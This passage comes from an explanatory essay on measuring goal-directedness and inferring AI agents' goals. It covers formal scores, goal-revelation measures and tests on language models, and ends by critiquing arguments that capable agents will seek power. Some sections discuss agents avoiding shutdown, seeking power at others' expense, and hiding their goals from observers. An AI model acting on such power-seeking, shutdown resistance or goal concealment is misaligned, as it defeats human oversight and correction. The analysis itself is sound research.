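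The other experiment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. With one action in ten replaced, known-utility MEG was 2.4 and unknown-utility MEG was 26.1, so the best utility found scored more than ten times as high as the real one. With half replaced, the figures were 0.2 and 2.9, and with nine in ten replaced, both were close to zero. A likely reason for the gap at one in ten is that, in the model, an agent makes fewer mistakes where they would lose more utility, whereas this agent made as many next to the cliff as anywhere else. A utility with a smaller penalty for falling could then fit the agent's actions better, even though its plan came from a reward with a severe penalty.

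### Means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about policies that pursue one thing for the sake of another. An intermediate variable *screens off* a final one when, once we know its value, knowing the system's decisions tells us nothing more about the final outcome. In that case the policy scores at least as high towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one:

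MEG_final(π) ≤ MEG_intermediate(π)

Any utility over final outcomes can be converted into one over intermediate outcomes by giving each intermediate outcome the average utility of the final outcomes that follow it. Because of the screening off, this average is the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility before and after the conversion, and both utilities lead to the same models of behaviour. So an observer can predict at least as much with utilities over intermediate outcomes as with utilities over final outcomes. She may be able to predict more, since some utilities over intermediate outcomes don't correspond to any final goal.

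Suppose a prize draw follows each run of the tree, with a 90% chance of winning after B or C, 20% after D and 10% after A. A system that wants the prize has no reason to prefer B to C. If it always goes to B, the goal "win the prize" predicts its button press no better than a coin toss between B and C, so the score towards the prize is ln 3 = 1.10. The score towards the end state is still 1.79. If B alone had the best chance of winning, both scores would be 1.79, and an observer couldn't tell from them whether the system wanted B or the prize.

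MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate targets *pseudo-terminal goals*. They consider them useful in practice because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. If an agent has a goal for next week and can affect next week only through tomorrow's situation, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week.

The first move in the tree is another example. If we treat it as the only decision and the button press that follows as part of the environment, it affects the end state only by taking the system to A or to the junction. For a system that always goes right and ends at B, this decision scores 0.69 towards being at the junction and 0.69 towards ending at B. Someone who studied only first moves would find that a goal of being at the junction explains them perfectly, though the system may go there only to reach B.

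The theorem doesn't cover cases where the best means depends on circumstances. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a woman takes an umbrella only when it rains. The goal of staying dry predicts her behaviour on rainy days but not on other days, when she stays dry either way. Her score towards staying dry is half of ln 2, or about 0.35. Her score towards carrying an umbrella is zero, because she carries one on half of all days, as she would if she flipped a coin. The umbrella doesn't screen off staying dry, because the weather affects both whether she takes it and whether she stays dry.

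### The choice of variables

These examples all depend on which variables the observer chooses. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as a serious limitation. If the target is the system's own actions and the class of utilities is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the system is optimizing.

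Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Its score towards cheese is zero, however systematically it searches. They object that no mouse could score higher there, so the zero doesn't show that this one lacks the goal. The objection is correct, but it counts mainly against reading the score as a fact about the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues themselves recommend reading it as a measure of the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, and a grid without cheese provides none.

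Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and each can see where the other goes. When one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer has the same problem, because she can't predict what a cheese-loving mouse would do without knowing what it expects its rival to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

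### Counting the length of a goal

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a score that is also based on a single suitable goal but penalizes complex goals. A policy scores at least g if, for some utility function and some beliefs about the world, every policy that earns at least as much utility needs a description at least g longer than those of the utility function and beliefs combined. One version also counts the time and memory that the calculations need.

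For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a list of good moves for every position would be far longer. A program can therefore score high for the goal of winning if playing as well as it does takes a long description or a lot of calculation. A contrived utility that rewards a system for whatever it does takes about as long to describe as the policy, so it gives a score of about zero. The tree is too simple to produce high scores, since "reach B" is about as long as "go right and press button 1".

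Like MEG, this score requires only that *some* suitable goal exists. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scored high enough for one goal and just as high for a second, then pursuing the second would be nearly the best way to achieve the first. This would have limited goal ambiguity in very capable systems. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was false, but that a different version might hold. A comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an overview of this research programme, raises a further problem with its measure of agency, ADAM, which may give some very agentic programs a low score because explicit optimisation algorithms can be short.

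### Giving a language model its goal

Researchers often give a language model its goal in the prompt, as in the block-building tests of *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. For an agent with policy π and capabilities c, the score in those tests is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (best E[R] possible with c − E[R_random])

Here R is the return on the assigned task. The hard part is estimating the best return the agent could get with its own capabilities, which the researchers do by testing the parts of each task separately.

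In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10% of the block's height. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes the same errors and always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. If the model's real towers are shorter than the simulated ones, it has failed to use an ability it showed on the smaller task.

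The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that the score measures a fairly stable property of each model. All eight models are now old, so current ones might score quite differently.

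Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but encouragement alone didn't bring performance up to what the model's abilities allowed. This supports the researchers' claim that ability doesn't fully explain performance.

Assigning a goal in advance has two advantages over MEG's search. Nobody can improve the fit by picking a goal after seeing the behavior, and the score doesn't drop because a task is easy. In the tree, a system assigned the goal "anything but A" that always goes right gets a full score of 1.

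However, the researchers point out that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model with either aim might stop taking measurements early. The researchers note that people, too, always weigh an explicit goal against background ones such as saving energy.

A perfect score also doesn't show which goal a model has. A model that builds the tallest possible tower may be trying to follow its instructions, impress its examiners or just build tall towers. All of these goals lead to the same tower in this test, so each gets a score of 1.

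Changing the instructions can help to separate them. Suppose we pick B, C or D at random each time and tell the system in the tree to go there, and it always complies. If we consider only utilities over end states, its MEG is 0.69, since it always avoids A but otherwise seems to press buttons at random. If the utility can also depend on the instruction, the score rises to 1.79. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an observer can fully appreciate such an agent's goal-directedness only by including the instruction in the target. In this example, "do as instructed" explains behaviour that a fixed favourite end state can't. But this still doesn't show why the system follows instructions, or what it would do without them.

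### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues also assign a goal, but they examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid. On the smallest grids (7×7), 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest (15×15). Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply drawn to one corner or direction.

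A wrong move may mean that the model has stopped pursuing the goal or that it has the goal's location wrong. To distinguish these, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, then calculated the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be chance, because several moves are often optimal at once. Still, the figure suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

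This helps assess how consistently the model pursues its assigned goal, but the map shows only where the model places the goal square, which a model could represent accurately whatever its goal. Arghal and colleagues also haven't shown that the activity they read causes the model's choices. The model's moves changed only when they altered that activity in all layers of the network at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

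They also added a key to the grid. When the key opened a door that blocked the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75% were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

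A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its moves were optimal slightly more often than on the same grid without the key (76% against 74%), although it reached the goal slightly less often (71% against 76%). A model that always took the route with the key and made no mistakes would get a perfect score for pursuing the assigned goal, however strong its preference for the key.

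## Which observations tell the goals apart

Arghal and colleagues discovered their model's preference for keys only because they built grids where that preference changed its moves. On a grid without keys, a model with the preference makes the same moves as one without it. An observer learns about a goal only when the goals she is considering would lead to different actions, and in simple cases she can calculate how much she learns.

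### What one act reveals

Suppose that N goals are equally likely and each recommends exactly one act. The observer's uncertainty, measured by *entropy*, is then log₂ N bits. This is the number of yes-or-no questions she would need to find the goal if every answer ruled out half of the list. If n of the goals recommend the act she sees, those n remain, still equally likely, and her uncertainty falls to log₂ n. The act has given her

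log₂ N − log₂ n = −log₂(n/N)

bits of information, where n/N is the share of goals that recommend the act.

In the tree, each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Going right is optimal for three of the four goals, so seeing that move gives her −log₂(3/4) = 0.42 bits. Going left is optimal for only one, so seeing it gives her the full 2 bits. If the system goes right, she gets the remaining 1.58 bits when it presses a button.

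The more goals an act serves, the less it reveals about which one the system has. With 99 exits at the junction, going right gives only 0.01 bits of information about its goal. Similarly, the saver's friends learn little from a deposit in a savings account, which fits nearly every plan she might have, but they would learn more from a ten-year lease on a shop with a bread oven, which fits very few.

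Mistakes reduce the information further. If the system turns the wrong way one time in ten, going right gives 0.25 bits and going left gives 0.79, since a left turn may be a mistake. If some goals are more likely than others, an act can even leave the observer less certain than before. Suppose the system makes no mistakes, and she is 97% sure that its goal is A and gives B, C and D 1% each. If it goes right, she learns that the goal isn't A, but her uncertainty rises from 0.24 bits to 1.58.

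Distant goals are harder to infer from a single action than near ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) study systems that learn from recordings without stated goals by treating a state the agent later reached as if it had been the goal. They prove that the information an action carries about a later state never increases with the number of steps between them, provided that the recorded agent chose each action based only on its current state. The information falls when different paths lead to the same state. For example, a robot can move three objects to their places in six different orders, and the final arrangement doesn't show which object it moved first.

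Zhou and colleagues also found that, in practice, systems that simply imitated the recordings got worse at reaching even nearby goals when they had trained on distant ones, and the goal they were given had less influence on their behavior. The goals in this theorem are states that the agent happened to reach, whether or not it intended to. Still, the theorem fits MacDermott and colleagues' result that a system can look more goal-directed towards a means than towards the end that the means serves.

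Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, has studied the same information from the agent's side. According to *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020), he and van Dijk limited how much an agent's actions could depend on its goal, given what had happened so far. *First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification* (2017) describes how van Dijk and co-authors found subgoals using *relevant goal information*, the part of the information about the goal that affects the agent's actions. This information changes suddenly when the agent reaches a subgoal. At the start of the tree, the agent's move depends only on whether the goal is A. At the junction, its move depends on which of B, C and D is the goal, which an observer could not have learned from the earlier move.

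### Reporting ambiguity beside a score

A goal-directedness score would be more useful with a measure of ambiguity next to it. One candidate is the size of the compatible reward set, and another is the entropy that remains once the observer has updated her beliefs about the goal. Here are both for the tree, with the entropy calculated first for the system's favourite end state and then for its full ranking of all four:

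| Observed | Compatible rewards | Uncertainty about the favourite | Uncertainty about the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 2 bits | 4.58 bits |
| right | 75% | 1.58 bits | 4.17 bits |
| right, then B | 25% | 0 bits | 2.58 bits |
| left | 25% | 0 bits | 2.58 bits |

The last two columns differ because entropy depends on which goals the observer wants to tell apart. An observer may know the favourite without knowing the ranking, so an entropy figure means little without the list of goals used to compute it.

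Entropy is also sensitive to the assumption that the system acts optimally. If the observer allows a small margin of 0.1 for imperfection and considers all compatible rewards equally likely, seeing "right, then B" makes her only 71% sure that B is the favourite. Her uncertainty about the favourite is then 1.3 bits instead of zero, so she loses almost two-thirds of the information she gained by assuming optimality.

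Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average the information over everything that might happen and call the result *goal revelation*:

I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

Here G is the goal, ξ is the whole course of events, H(G) is the entropy beforehand and H(G | ξ) is the average entropy afterwards. For the full ranking in the tree, goal revelation is 2 bits out of 4.58. The other 2.58 bits stay hidden because different goals lead to the same behaviour, as when two systems both go to B but rank A, C and D differently. More would stay hidden if different behaviours looked the same from outside, for example if B and C were behind a single door that the observer couldn't see past.

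A system can fully reveal its goal without ever achieving it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that scrambling which outcome each goal leads to doesn't change goal revelation. Suppose someone secretly rewires the junction so that button 1 leads to C, button 2 to D and button 3 to B. An observer who knows about the wiring can still work out from the end state which button the system pressed and which outcome it was aiming for.

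### How long a goal can stay hidden

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, propose measuring an environment by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take along a best route to one goal while still being on a best route to another. After one more step, at most one goal still fits. In their example, airport security staff may want to know early whether a passenger is heading for domestic flights, to the left of the entrance hall, or international flights, to the right. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before she has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. Adding a single barrier makes everyone turn immediately and reduces it to 0, without lengthening anyone's shortest route.

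The measure is 1 in the tree, because going right is the first step towards B, C and D. It would still be 1 with 99 exits, since it counts steps, not the number of goals left. It also describes the worst case, whereas a system that goes left reveals its favourite at once.

Barriers can't make the tree better at telling the goals apart, because going right is the only way to reach three of the end states. The version with four buttons at the start and no junction reveals the most about which goal the system would have, because the first press shows its favourite end state. But every policy there scores 1 on Xu and Rivera's measure, so that version gives no evidence of whether the system has a goal at all.

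Keren and colleagues assume that agents act optimally, that actions are deterministic and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) drops the assumption of optimality and allows, for example, agents that overvalue immediate rewards or a neural network trained on human behaviour. It calculates the measure by counting the opening moves shared by *every* goal. This gives 0 for the tree, because a system that wants A turns left at once. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) keeps the comparison between pairs of goals, which seems better when there are more than two goals.

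The same paper also considers how to design environments that keep goals private. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* mentions work that trained agents themselves to reveal or hide information about their goals through their actions, depending on the sign of one term in the training objective. In the tree, a system that wants C and is trying to hide it can go right with little risk of revealing its goal. At the junction, it has to choose between pressing button 2, which reveals the goal, and sometimes pressing another button, which reduces its reward.

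### Closing the preferred exit

A system with a fixed policy repeats itself on every run, so the observer has to change something to learn more.

Suppose the system has the sample reward (0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.5 for D), but the observer doesn't know this. On the first run it goes right and presses button 2, ending at C. She jams button 2, makes sure the system knows, and watches again. This time it goes left to A, so she learns that being at the junction wasn't its main aim, because it could still have gone there. She then blocks the way to A as well, and the system goes right and presses button 3 to reach D.

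These three choices show that the full ranking is C, A, D, B. They provide 2, 1.58 and 1 bits, which add up to the 4.58 bits of uncertainty she started with. The share of compatible rewards falls from 25% after the first run to 8% after the second and 4% after the third.

It matters which exit she closes. If she had jammed button 1 first, the system would have gone to C again and she would have learned nothing. The system also has to know about the change. Otherwise it will go right and press the jammed button, and she may wrongly conclude that it prefers standing at the junction to being at A.

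Amin and Singh apply a similar idea to mazes, where the experimenter can build walls but can't teleport the agent. Their method chooses each new maze to rule out as much as possible of the set of compatible rewards, whatever the agent does. They tested it on ten-by-ten grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even with the best of the many single-maze methods they tried, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, half the full range. They report that choosing new mazes this way is effective for finding the real reward.

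### Measuring how much it prefers one thing to another

A ranking doesn't show how strong the preferences are. Rewards of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 for A, B, C and D produce the same three choices as rewards of 0.02, 0, 1 and 0.01, although in the second case nearly all the reward is for C.

The observer can measure the strength of the system's preferences by offering it gambles. Suppose the system can have A for certain, or a gamble that gives C with probability p and B otherwise. If A is worth 0.6 on a scale where B is worth 0 and C is worth 1, the system should take the gamble when p is above 0.6 and choose A when p is below 0.6. The observer first offers p = 0.5, and the system chooses A. It then takes the gamble at 0.75 and 0.625, and chooses A at 0.5625. From these four choices, the observer learns that A is worth between 0.5625 and 0.625. Three more choices narrow this range to less than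 0.01.

Amin and Singh prove that this works in general for an optimal agent with a fixed reward attached to each state, if the experimenter can arrange the environment however she likes. She first finds the best state with a knockout tournament, in which she pairs the states, lets the agent either stay in each state or switch to its partner, and keeps the preferred state from each pair. She finds the worst state in the same way, then compares every other state with gambles between the best and the worst. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, fewer than 30 are enough.

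This low number is slightly misleading, because the experimenter sees the agent's choice in every state of each environment. In a tournament with a thousand states, the first round contains 500 choices. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that anyone could rearrange an agent's world so freely.

An observer who knows the agent's discount rate can use delays instead of gambles to compare rewards. In one maze, Amin and Singh's agent walks to square y if it is at most four steps away and square x is at least 11 steps away. If the discount rate is 0.8 and the agent stays at whichever square it reaches, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) of the reward at x.

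Gambles also help the coin collector's friends distinguish goals that years of watching her collect couldn't separate. The earlier choice between 100 certain coins and a coin toss for 300 or nothing shows whether she values all coins equally or cares less about each new one, but it can't show whether she just wants more than her brother. If she has no coins yet and he has 120, she needs to win the toss to beat him, so she takes it, just as she would if she valued all coins equally. Her friends can then raise the certain amount to 130 coins. If she wants to beat her brother, she now takes the certain coins, but if she values all coins equally, she still takes the toss.

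### Free resources and useless ones

A similar test can show whether a system wants a resource for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the resource is only a means, the system should stop pursuing it once it has all it can use or has nothing left to use it for. The observer can therefore give the system plenty of the resource, or make the resource useless, and see whether the system keeps pursuing it.

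To give the junction away in the tree, the observer starts the system there, with the extra "wait" button that keeps it there. A system whose goal is C presses button 2 immediately, while one whose goal is to have options, such as an empowerment-maximiser, waits. To make the junction useless, the observer closes all three exits. A system with the sample reward then goes left, while one that assigns a value of more than 0.6 to being at the junction still goes right. If the second system had assigned C a higher value than waiting, both would have gone right in the original tree, and the observer couldn't have distinguished them by their first move alone.

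Suppose the saver inherits two million euros. If she opens a bakery the next month, her friends learn what she was saving for. If she keeps saving a third of her salary, she may simply like having money, or she may have a goal that could absorb far more than two million, such as founding a hospital. Giving a system free resources therefore distinguishes means from ends only if there is a point at which the system has enough. Making the resource useless avoids this difficulty. If her savings were in banknotes that would become worthless on Friday, a plan to found a hospital would give her no reason to work overtime for more of them on Thursday.

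Even then, she may not have heard about Friday, or she may be working overtime out of habit. The same doubt applies to Arghal and colleagues' useless key, because their model may have expected keys to matter, as they do in games. If a system can remember earlier runs, letting it discover that the key opens nothing should correct a mistaken expectation but not remove a preference for keys. Collecting the key should also require a detour, which is better evidence of a preference. When two routes are equally short, a model that is indifferent to keys may take the one with the key half of the time.

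### Two environments or two discount rates

In Cao and colleagues' formula for an agent whose choices are partly random, one environment leaves one free number for each state. A second environment gives a second formula for the same reward, and the two must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)

The subscripts refer to the two environments, and v₁ and v₂ are the unknown values of the states. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations for only 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations without their two logarithm terms hold only when v₁ or v₂ is the same for every state. For such a pair, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. Two identical environments fail this test because any v₁ satisfies the equations without the logarithm terms if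 v₂ is equal to it.

The environments can also differ only in the discount rate. Suppose a system with λ = 1 moves between two rooms, X and Y, and can stay or move at each step. With a discount rate of 0, it cares only about the current step. If it then stays and moves equally often in both rooms, the two actions must pay the same within each room. With a discount rate of 0.9, it moves from X to Y three times in four and from Y to X one time in four. Its preference for moving to Y is now ln 3 = 1.10, all of which must come from the future, so

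0.9 × (V(Y) − V(X)) = 1.10

and Y is worth 1.22 more than X. The system can go to either room next, wherever it is and at no extra cost, so the difference must come from the current step. A step in Y therefore pays 1.22 more than a step in X. If it had moved from X to Y three times in four at both discount rates, the observer would have concluded that the move itself was rewarding.

An observer usually can't set an agent's discount rate directly, but she can make a run more likely to end after each step, which gives the agent less reason to care about later steps.

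Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the value-distinguishing condition into one that a computer can check. The n × k equations must include 2n − 1 independent ones, which leaves only the constant undetermined. They proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. All 100 pairs of randomly generated environments they tried passed the test. A grid of 100 squares also passed, both when they varied how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square and when they varied only the discount rate.

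They also found a common case where no number of environments is enough. If part of the state, like the weather, changes independently of what the agent does, the reward attached to that part can't be fully recovered. A woman may enjoy sunny days far more than rainy ones, but she can't make the sun shine, so this enjoyment on its own never affects what she does.

An observer may be able to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without fully identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when watching the agent there would narrow down the reward no further. Every reward compatible with the earlier behaviour then predicts the new behaviour correctly. In a grid with wind, after observing the agent under four different winds, they could predict what it would do in other winds, although they still couldn't identify its reward.

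Prior knowledge about the form of the reward can help too. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations required. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

These results require the agent's mistakes to follow the assumed formula and the observer to know the probability of each action. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model. Their results extend to a wider class of random choice, but the observer still has to know which kind the agent makes.

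### When the goal may change too

All of these tests assume that the goal stays the same when the environment changes. When the observer jams button 2 and the system goes to A, she infers that A was already its second choice. But losing access to C may have changed the system's preferences. If goals can change freely with the environment, each environment has its own set of compatible rewards, and observing the system in one environment won't narrow the set for another.

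The observer can repair button 2 and watch again. If the system returns to C, a lasting change of goal becomes unlikely. However, its goal may still be C only while button 2 works and A otherwise. We can treat this as a fixed goal by including the button's condition in the state description, but this adds states, and with them more rewards to rule out. At some point the observer has to assume that goals are simpler than they could be.

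Shehab and colleagues make such assumptions precise for an agent whose reward changes during a task. One assumption is that the reward at every moment is a weighted sum of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. In their example, an agent on a small grid cares about a home square and a water square, and the weight it gives to each drifts over time. Their method looks for compatible rewards that need as few features as possible. The recovered rewards predicted the agent's behaviour on grids with new barriers or hard-to-leave squares almost as well as the real reward did.

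Another assumption is that the reward changes rarely. The method works backwards from the end of the task, covering as many steps as one fixed reward can explain, then records a change and starts again from there. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest number of changes that can account for the behaviour.

In a test on ten agents whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps, the method found all five changes when given the exact policy. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, it needed 8 million runs to find all five. It found 3.5 changes on average with a million runs, and only about one with 200,000. Because the method reports a change only when the data can't be explained without one, an observer with too few recordings will think the agent's goals are more stable than they are.

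## What this means for claims of instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues, like many others, quote his statement of the argument.

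The saver and the decision tree seem to support him, since many goals would lead a person to save or a system to take the right-hand branch. But when behaviour fits many goals, an observer can also misjudge whether a system has a goal and what it will do next.

### "It scores as goal-directed, so it will seek power"

It may be true that a system's high score shows it has some goal, and that most goals favour gaining power. But to conclude that this system's goal favours gaining power, we must also assume that its goal is typical, and the behaviour that earned the score may already show that it isn't.

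Suppose the system always goes right and ends at B, which scores 1.5 on Xu and Rivera's measure. We then offer it a choice between B and a corridor that leads to two new end states, E and F. The corridor keeps more options open, and it is better for two-thirds of all reward functions. But the system's behaviour fits only the reward functions that rank B above A, C and D. B is worth 0.8 on average under those, and two-thirds of them also rank B above both E and F.

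A system can even score as strongly goal-directed on both measures by giving up its options. Suppose A is a state in which the system is off, and the start has 100 buttons, one leading to A and 99 to the junction. A system that always presses the button for A switches itself off every time. It scores 25, because A is best for a quarter of rewards and a random policy presses that button one time in a hundred. Its MEG is ln 100, or 4.61, compared with 1.11 for a system that always takes the same route to B.

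To make the argument work, an observer needs evidence about which goal the system has, for example from closing exits. She then has to work out which actions best serve that goal in the new situation. The score doesn't provide enough information for either step.

### "It seeks power, so it has a goal"

The word "seeks" makes this sound safer than it is, because we normally use it only for things that have goals. Turner and colleagues define it technically, so that an action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. By that definition, a system that flips a coin at the start of the tree seeks power in half of its runs.

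A right turn multiplies the odds that the system has a goal by only 1.5, so an observer who initially thought this was 10% likely should now think it is 14% likely. More exits would barely strengthen the evidence, since the multiplier can never exceed 2.

The multiplier can also be less than 1. With 100 buttons at the start, a random policy reaches the junction 99% of the time, so seeing the system there multiplies the odds by 0.76 and lowers the observer's probability from 10% to 8%. Avoiding trouble is poor evidence of a goal when a random policy would usually avoid it too.

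Repeated observations give stronger evidence that a system has a goal, but they also favor a goal of keeping options open over an ordinary one. Suppose the observer watches the system at ten forks like the one in the tree, each with new end states, and it goes right every time. A system with random rewards would do this 5.6% of the time and a coin-flipper 0.1%, so the odds of a goal rise by a factor of 58. But a system rewarded simply for having options would go right every time, while one with an ordinary goal should sometimes have a reason to go left. Ten right turns are therefore 18 times as probable for the option-seeking system as for one with random rewards, and this factor grows with every further right turn.

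A habit of turning right explains the ten turns equally well. The observer can test for that by swapping left and right at some forks.

### "We don't know its goal, so we can't predict it"

Anyone who believes in instrumental convergence has to reject this argument, because the thesis is meant to predict what agents will do even when nobody knows their goals. The argument fails whenever the same next action is best for every compatible goal.

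Suppose there is a closed door between the first right turn and the junction. If the system is optimal and has gone right, its favourite must be B, C or D, and it has to open the door to reach any of them. The observer can therefore be certain that it will open the door, but she can only guess which button it will press at the junction.

| Situation | Possible favourites | Best prediction | Chance that it is correct |
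|---|---|---|---|
| First move | A, B, C, D | right | 75% |
| At the door | B, C, D | opens it | 100% |
| At the three buttons | B, C, D | any one button | 33% |
| Same tree again, after ending at B | B | right, then B | 100% |
| Same tree with button 1 jammed | B | right | 67% |

At the door, she predicts perfectly even though she doesn't know the system's favourite. When button 1 is jammed, she knows the favourite but not the second choice, so she is wrong one time in three.

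Predictions that don't depend on an agent's goal tend to work while the agent is gathering means, and stop working when it uses them. If a woman is saving money and her friends don't know what for, they can be fairly sure that she'll turn down a two-year phone contract next week, but they have no idea where she'll be living in ten years. Such predictions may be enough to tell whether a system will resist losing its options, but not what it would do with them.

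### A correlation that follows from the definition

In the small environments that Xu and Rivera tested, policies with high scores tended to keep more options open, which they see as a sign that their score is connected to power-seeking. Citing the finding as experimental support for instrumental convergence would go further than they do.

However, a policy scores higher when it resembles optimal policies for random rewards, and Turner and colleagues' theorems are about those same policies. In the tree, going right is optimal for 75% of rewards according to the theory, and the score for going right is that same 75% divided by 50%. The score and the theory were bound to agree, so we learn little from finding that they do.

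Turner noticed a similar problem in his own early work. In the blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one relationship he had shown between power-seeking and instrumental convergence "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. He softened the language of an earlier post, though he still thought there was a good chance a more general theorem existed.

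The correlation doesn't follow from the definition alone, however. In the version of the tree with no junction, every policy scores 1, so there is no correlation. With 100 buttons, the correlation reverses: going to the junction is still optimal for 75% of rewards, but policies that go there score 0.76, while those that go to A score 25. Xu and Rivera's result therefore shows that, in their environments, random policies lose their options more often than optimal ones do.

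Independent evidence would need a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't use random rewards. For example, researchers could give many systems the same task and measure how fully each uses its abilities, as in the block-building tests. They could then check whether the systems that use their abilities more fully also gather more resources than the task needs.

### Worth having and worth getting

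Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's statement conflates the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026) draws the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

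In the tree, going right is free. Suppose it now costs a fee c, which we subtract from the return. Going right is then better only if the best of B, C and D exceeds A by more than c, which is true for a share of rewards equal to

0.75 − c + c⁴/4

Going right is optimal for 65% of rewards with a fee of 0.1, 50% with a fee of 0.25, and 27% with a fee of 0.5. The junction is as useful as before to a system already there, but a moderate fee removes the tendency to go there.

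One reply is that the drawbacks of gaining power would be minor for a superintelligent agent. This seems partly right, because time and the risk of failure are drawbacks for a great many goals, and a more capable agent needs less time and fails less often. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that its drawbacks are minor without assuming something about its desires. That seems too quick for time and risk, but greater ability wouldn't reduce other drawbacks, such as the harm a robbery does to people the agent cares about.

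It also isn't obvious what it means for power to help with a goal. Nate Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Whether an option promotes a goal depends on what the agent will do after taking it. For example, if the system wants C, going right raises its chance of success from zero to one if it then presses button 2, but only to a third if it presses a button at random.

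How much power an agent wants also matters. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on many agents pursuing so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its rivals, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

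Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show how far an agent would go to gain power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad objects that their results on shutdown support only a later step in the argument. An agent that already wants to disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off, but this doesn't show that an agent would want to disempower humanity.

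The theorems are somewhat stronger than this suggests, because they cover agents with all kinds of goals. Even a harmless goal can bring an agent into conflict with someone who wants to turn it off. But in the theorems, an agent often gives up nothing by avoiding shutdown, just as it gives up nothing by going right in the tree. An agent that would avoid shutdown under those conditions might not do so if it had to hurt someone.

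### What random desires predict

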